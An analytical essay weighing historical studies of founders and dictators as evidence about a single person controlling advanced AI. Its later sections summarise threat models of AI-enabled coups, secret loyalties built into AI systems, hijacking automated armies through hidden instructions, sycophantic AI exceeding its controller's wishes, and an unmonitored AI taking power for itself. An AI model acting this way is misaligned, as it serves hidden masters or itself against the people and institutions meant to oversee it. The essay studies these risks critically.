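Keeping a founder's party in power is easier to measure than keeping his values in people's heads. Three studies come closest.

Assouad (2021), in *Charismatic Leaders and Nation-Building*, studied the visits that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, made to more than a quarter of the country's cities between 1923 and 1938. His government was promoting "Pure Turkish", a language it had purged of Arabic and Persian words. Assouad compared the first names parents gave their children in places Atatürk visited and places he did not, before and after the visits. Atatürk chose his destinations, so she also used districts he visited only because they were on his route.

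Atatürk's visits increased the use of Pure Turkish names by 7 percent. If 10 in every 100 children would otherwise have had such names, that is less than one extra child per 100. An earlier version of the study, Assouad (2020), *Charismatic Leaders and Nation Building*, found that the effect came mainly from cities where he met local notables rather than crowds. It also found that Atatürk was more effective than his prime minister, İsmet İnönü, which suggests that people were responding to the man as well as the state. But a name shows what parents wanted when the child was born, and the child keeps it for life whether or not he shares their views.

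Edward Miguel's *Tribe or Nation?* (2004) compared a rural district in western Kenya with a similar one in Tanzania. In Tanzania, Nyerere had promoted Swahili as the national language, taught a shared national history in schools and abolished the chiefs' official powers. Kenya's presidents had relied much more on ethnic patronage. In the Kenyan district, ethnically mixed communities raised less money for their schools than communities with one main ethnic group. Miguel found no such gap in the Tanzanian district, about fifteen years after Nyerere left the presidency.

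This fits the idea that Nyerere's nation-building lasted. But the study covers only one district on each side of the border, so it cannot separate the effects of his policies from those of other differences between the two countries. Swahili, for example, was already more widely spoken in Tanzania at independence.

*Heroes and Villains*, a French study by Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues (2021), relies more on chance. Philippe Pétain commanded the French army at Verdun for part of the 1916 battle and became a national hero. The army rotated its regiments through Verdun, and Cagé and colleagues report that 53 percent of line regiments happened to serve there under him. Because regiments recruited locally, men from some towns served under Pétain and men from others did not, for reasons unrelated to the towns' politics.

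In 1940 Pétain became head of the Vichy government, which collaborated with Nazi Germany. *Heroes and Villains* uses intelligence files on 95,314 people and finds that towns whose regiments had served under him at Verdun produced 7 percent more collaborators per head. If the files were nearly complete, France had about 23 collaborators for every 10,000 people, so the effect was fewer than two extra people per 10,000. These towns had also moved to the right in elections between the wars, and the gap widened after Pétain openly took up authoritarian views, according to the paper's published abstract. The effect spread beyond the veterans to other people.

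The wartime result shows Pétain's influence as a hero while he was running the country, so it doesn't show that his influence lasted. The elections after 1945 are better evidence of that, because a court had by then convicted him of treason. Cagé and colleagues found that the difference in voting continued and was most noticeable during social crises. A founder's influence may therefore be invisible in quiet years and return when people are frightened.

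### What keeps the influence going

Values passed on only within families should fade. Suppose a founder's influence makes some behaviour 7 percent more common in certain towns, and each generation passes on a share *s* of the difference. After *n* generations the difference is 7 × *s*ⁿ percent. If parents pass on half, the difference falls to 0.4 percent after four generations, or about a century. If they pass on 80 percent, it is still 2.9 percent.

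Schools can stop the decline. If parents pass on half of a difference of 7 percentage points and schools add back 3.5 points in every generation, the difference stays at 7 points for as long as the schools keep teaching the same thing. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a government that controls the curriculum can keep a founder's ideas alive long after everyone who met him has died. The ideas could weaken quickly if a later government changed the lessons. The three studies measured effects over decades, and none shows that a ruler's values last for centuries.

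Choosing a successor is less reliable. Franco named Juan Carlos, a prince of Spain's former royal family, as his heir in 1969, and told Spaniards that he had left everything "tied up, and well tied up". Juan Carlos had sworn loyalty to the regime's principles, but within a year of Franco's death in November 1975, Franco's parliament had voted for free elections. Juan Carlos had a claim to the throne that did not depend on Franco, and Spain's businesses wanted to join the European Community, which admitted only democracies.

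Kim Il-sung was more successful. He presented his son Kim Jong-il as heir in 1980, fourteen years before he died, which gave the son time to put his own people in charge of the party and army. Kim Jong-il's only claim to power was his father's glory, so he had a strong reason to protect it. Even the nuclear talks that Kim Il-sung had reopened with former American president Jimmy Carter in June 1994 continued after Kim Il-sung's death in July and produced an agreement that October.

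A ruler who retires to watch over his successor also risks being pushed aside. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan gave up the presidency in 2019 to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev but kept control of the Security Council. When protests broke out in January 2022, Tokayev forced him off the council and arrested his former intelligence chief. Karibayeva (2025), in *Ungrateful Successors*, assembled data on 1,272 authoritarian successions since 1946 and argues that successors turn on their predecessors when the old ruler stays active in politics and the new one faces a legitimacy crisis. Jiang, Xi and Xie, in *In the Shadows of Great Men*, similarly conclude that an ageing leader's succession arrangements place an "important, yet impermanent" check on later leaders.

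Successors also control how people remember the founder. North Korea's 1998 constitution made the dead Kim Il-sung "eternal president", which left his son without a living rival for the title. In Turkey, Atatürk's memory had become useful to his opponents as well as his heirs by 1951, when the party that had just defeated the one he founded made it a crime to insult his memory.

A government can take away a founder's reputation too, as Khrushchev did when he denounced Stalin in 1956. Five years later the party removed Stalin's body from the mausoleum in Red Square and renamed Stalingrad. But later Russian governments allowed his reputation as a victorious war leader to recover. In a 2019 Levada Center poll, 70 percent of Russians said he had played a positive role in their country's history, and most of them were born after he died.

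## Whether the evidence extends to one person controlling advanced AI

Hitler, Stalin and Mao all needed other people to carry out their orders, and their rule ended when they died. Some writers on artificial intelligence think advanced AI could remove both limits, and they use these dictators as evidence of how much it would then matter who was in control. They have in mind a sole controller, who directs advanced AI systems without needing anyone else's consent. Nobody has held that position, so the argument has to start from rulers who had much less power.

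Althaus and Baumann (2020) make the argument from history in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They call people malevolent if they have very high levels of at least some of four traits: narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (willingness to manipulate others for one's own ends). They think Hitler, Stalin and Mao had such traits, and that people like them often reach power because they crave it and have few scruples. With transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy and the balance of power, such a person might ignore safety warnings, make threats or establish a permanent dictatorship. In their most extreme example, Hitler or Stalin has AI that does what he wants, along with "mind uploading", a hypothetical way to avoid death by copying one's mind into a computer.

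Some of their evidence is biographical. They cite Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, for the claim that Hitler repeatedly watched a film of the executions of men who had plotted to kill him. Speer spent the decades after the war presenting himself as the decent man in Hitler's circle, so his account needs corroboration. For Mao they rely partly on a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, which many China specialists have criticised for its handling of sources. They also cite Jones and Olken's study of leaders' deaths, which is much better evidence but supports a narrower claim, because it measured economic growth, not leaders' character.

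Althaus and Baumann acknowledge the main weaknesses in their argument. A correlation between cruel rulers and mass death does not prove that the cruelty caused the deaths, and historians may notice dark traits more readily in rulers who did great harm. They also accept that extremist ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than rulers' personalities. They study personality anyway because tens of millions of people already work against extremism and instability, while few work on malevolent leaders. This neglect is a reason to fund research on personality but not evidence that personality caused the atrocities.

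Their better reply to the objection about ideology is that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's doctrine but did far less harm, which the Soviet record supports. Their list of kinder autocrats is less convincing because it includes Atatürk, whose government killed thousands of Kurds in Dersim in 1937–38, and Gorbachev and Juan Carlos, whose reputations rest largely on how their time in power turned out. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a short profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, endorses further work on the problem but calls its size unclear.

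### Belief systems instead of personality

A later essay that Althaus co-wrote, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, puts more weight on beliefs. It defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. It attributes 69 percent of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatical actors and less than 3 percent to democracies. The count excludes accidental famines because, the essay argues, deliberate killing better reflects what people want. The essay also argues that people's wishes will explain more of the remaining harm as technology prevents more accidents.

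These percentages depend heavily on judgement. The people who decided which killers were fanatics already knew what the killers had done, and they admit that they are not historians and are unsure about many cases.

An Indonesian sociologist, commenting on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, objected that violence also comes from worldviews that seem rational and moderate to the people who hold them. The sociologist's example was the anti-communist purge of 1965–66 in Indonesia, which killed between 500,000 and 1 million people with American encouragement. Althaus replied that fanatical anti-communism drove the killing, and that it violated liberal principles. He may be right, but if a massacre is enough to show that the killers were fanatics, the link between fanaticism and massacres is true by definition.

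If a movement's beliefs caused most of the damage, the individual ruler also mattered less to history, because the leader's deputy probably shared those beliefs and would have done similar things. This point matters less for the argument about AI, since a sole controller would need no movement. But Nazi and Maoist violence relied on large numbers of willing participants, and nobody has seen what a fanatic would do with obedient machines and no followers.

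### The inference in three steps

The argument from past dictators to a sole controller has three steps:

1. A ruler's own aims affect events more when less constrains him.
2. Advanced AI could remove constraints that have limited even dictators.
3. A sole controller's values would therefore affect events more than any past ruler's did.

The studies of autocrats' deaths and inbred monarchs give the first step some support for the kinds of regime they cover. But their samples were small, and they measured growth, territory and institutions within ordinary states. None measured how far a ruler's values shaped a whole civilisation.

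A sole controller would also be far outside that range. Even a country that scores −10 on the Polity index has generals who can plot and peasants who can hide grain. Suppose that one standard deviation of leader quality adds 1 percentage point to annual growth in a constrained state, and 2 points in a state one step less constrained. At least three rules for how the effect changes as constraints weaken further would fit these invented figures equally well.

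| Rule | Constrained state | One step less constrained | Three further steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step adds half as much as the one before | 1 point | 2 points | 2.9 points |
| Each step adds the same amount | 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
| Each step doubles the effect | 1 point | 2 points | 16 points |

Historical data cannot show which rule is right, because no ruler has governed under the conditions in the last column. Anyone who expects one person controlling advanced AI to matter far more than past autocrats did is assuming something like the rule in the bottom row.

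Freedom from constraint is not enough by itself for a leader to change a country's course. Jones and Olken detected no leader effect in the poorest countries, perhaps because rulers there could do little good or harm. Advanced AI would give its controller more capacity as well as more freedom, which makes this finding less of a problem for the argument. It would be a serious problem if the systems worked badly or the controller lacked the factories and power stations to use them.

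### Soldiers, officials and machines

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways police and soldiers restrain a government. They may overthrow a government that does too much harm to the people they come from, or let others overthrow it. They may also refuse particular orders. AI could weaken both checks by taking over surveillance and fighting.

In August 1991, the men who tried to depose Gorbachev planned to storm the Russian parliament, but officers in the KGB's special forces refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, and each has an 80 percent chance of going along. If they decide independently, all ten will go along only 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). If AI can do the work of eight of them, the plotters need only two, and the chance rises to 64 percent. Real commanders watch one another, so AI would probably raise the chance by less than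 this, but it would still raise it.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this idea in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), which describes three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal to him personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people then adopt. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the firm's newest system and start using it for their own ends. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that plotters could take over an automated army through hidden instructions or a cyberattack.

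These are scenarios, and the history of coups supports only their assumption that seizing power is easier when it requires fewer accomplices. It cannot show whether AI will be able to replace those accomplices.

Subordinates have also made rulers' crimes worse, as Greiser did in Poland and as Soviet police officials did when they asked for higher execution limits. A ruler who replaced his officials with AI would lose the ones who volunteer for atrocities as well as the ones who refuse. The outcome would depend more on what he wanted, whether that was better or worse than what his officials wanted.

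That is true only if the AI does what he tells it and no more. A system that tried too hard to please might act like the Germans who worked towards Hitler, guessing at its controller's wishes and exceeding them. The essay on fanaticism notes that many current language models flatter their users, and describes a hypothetical, far more powerful system that reshapes the world to match its user's beliefs without being asked.

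A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* questions whether the person would be in control at all. Someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and cannot easily have people monitor it, which would make it easy for an AI system with its own aims to take power. Papen made a similar mistake in expecting to control Hitler. If the commenter is right, some attempts at sole control would end with no human in control, and the would-be ruler's values would matter very little.

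### Death and foreign armies

The worst regimes of the twentieth century were rarely overthrown by their own people. The essay on fanaticism points out that Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and that foreign armies brought down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Death and foreign armies are therefore the constraints on dictators that matter most to the argument.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that a ruler's aims could outlast him even if people lived no longer than they do now. Institutions run by AI could store a detailed record of their goals, keep many copies, and correct any copy that drifted. The three argue that such institutions could pursue the same goals for millions of years if no outside power could destroy them. This would solve the problem Franco had, since he could choose his successor but not control what the successor did.

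Nothing in the historical record comes close to such durations. After the succession, regimes whose dictators had died in office fell at a rate of about 3 percent a year, which means half were gone within 23 years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need a yearly risk of falling of about 0.07 percent, and for a million years about 0.00007 percent. Exact copying might remove one cause of decay, the tendency of successors to want something else. Whether it would is an engineering question, and past dictatorships provide little evidence about it.

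Rival powers may also survive the arrival of advanced AI. Several American companies and China are developing it, and nuclear weapons may continue to deter conquest for some time, according to the essay on fanaticism. The essay cites a forecast from users of the site Metaculus, who put the chance that several powers, rather than one, will have transformative AI at 74 percent.

Rivals would limit how far the power of one person controlling advanced AI could spread, as the Royal Navy limited Napoleon's, but they might do little to help the people he already ruled. North Korea's government has survived beside much stronger countries partly because attacking it would be so destructive. If AI makes defence easier, which is plausible according to the essay, a ruler could be safe from both his own people and foreign armies.

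Competition could also leave a controller with less choice than he seems to have. Waltz thought that rivalry pushes rulers with different beliefs towards similar conduct, and rulers who compete through AI may have to automate their armies and economies whatever their values. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a similar structural explanation, in which governments and companies that no longer need people's work or loyalty could gradually drift away from human interests without any one person deciding that they should.

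### Whether the controller's values would decide

The third step requires the ruler's values to make the difference, not just his skill or information. Historical studies can seldom separate the three. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, an earlier note by Althaus, gives a reason to expect values to matter more in future. The greater an agent's technological power, the more its basic preferences determine what the world looks like. A ruler's results depend heavily on the weather, officials and luck when his tools are poor, but with nearly perfect tools he gets roughly what he asked for.

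Past rulers had far less control than one person with advanced AI might have, as Mao found with the Great Leap Forward and Gorbachev with his reforms. AI might have given Mao accurate harvest figures, but he would still have had to believe them. It might have helped Gorbachev hold the Soviet Union together if he had been willing to use it against his opponents.

A controller who meant well could therefore still do enormous harm by mistake. Sah's argument about centralised societies applies most strongly here, because nobody else's judgement would offset the controller's errors. The risk of such errors weakens the claim that his values in particular would decide the outcome, but it would still matter who he was.

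The historical record is also a poor guide to what a sole controller would want. Lenin, Hitler and Mao led parties that used violence to gain power, and people without a taste for violence seldom rise in such parties. A sole controller could instead be an elected president, a general or a company executive, and each route to power selects for different qualities. According to Althaus, Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, expects people to use future technology mainly for their own consumption. Althaus finds this plausible and thinks it less dangerous than rule by people who want others to suffer.

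The essay on fanaticism uses survey answers from 1,084 people in six countries to argue that wanting others to suffer is not rare. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent said in answer to three questions that people should create hell to punish the evil for ever if it did not exist, that such punishment should never end, and that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 percent gave all three answers.

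These results are weak evidence of what anyone would do with power. The analysis excludes about two-thirds of the 3,082 people surveyed for not meeting its criteria, and many of the rest answered inconsistently. Agreeing with a statement about hell also has no consequences for the respondent. The survey is a reason not to assume that everyone outside the usual list of tyrants would be safe, but it cannot show how many would be dangerous.

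### A starting belief

People who have to form a view about one person controlling advanced AI before such a person exists need a starting belief to revise as better evidence arrives. The record of past rulers supports some parts of that belief much better than others.

| Possible belief about a sole controller | Support from past rulers |
|---|---|
| It would matter a good deal who the person was, if the AI obeyed | Fairly good, though it comes from rulers with far less power |
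| The results could be much better or much worse than under shared control | Fairly good for economic growth, and the case histories show it for mass killing |
| The results would be worse on average | Some, because personalist regimes have grown more slowly and nobody corrects the ruler's mistakes |
| The person's values would matter more than ability or information | Weak, except where a ruler kept pursuing an aim after he knew the harm it did |
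| The person's influence would last for centuries | Almost none |

The first two rows are enough to justify caution about letting anyone become a sole controller, however good the candidate seems. Close colleagues can misjudge a candidate, as the Politburo did when it chose Gorbachev without knowing he was a reformer. Requiring several independent people to authorise the use of the most powerful systems would restore some of the constraints that past rulers faced, which would make the historical evidence a better guide to what those in charge might do.
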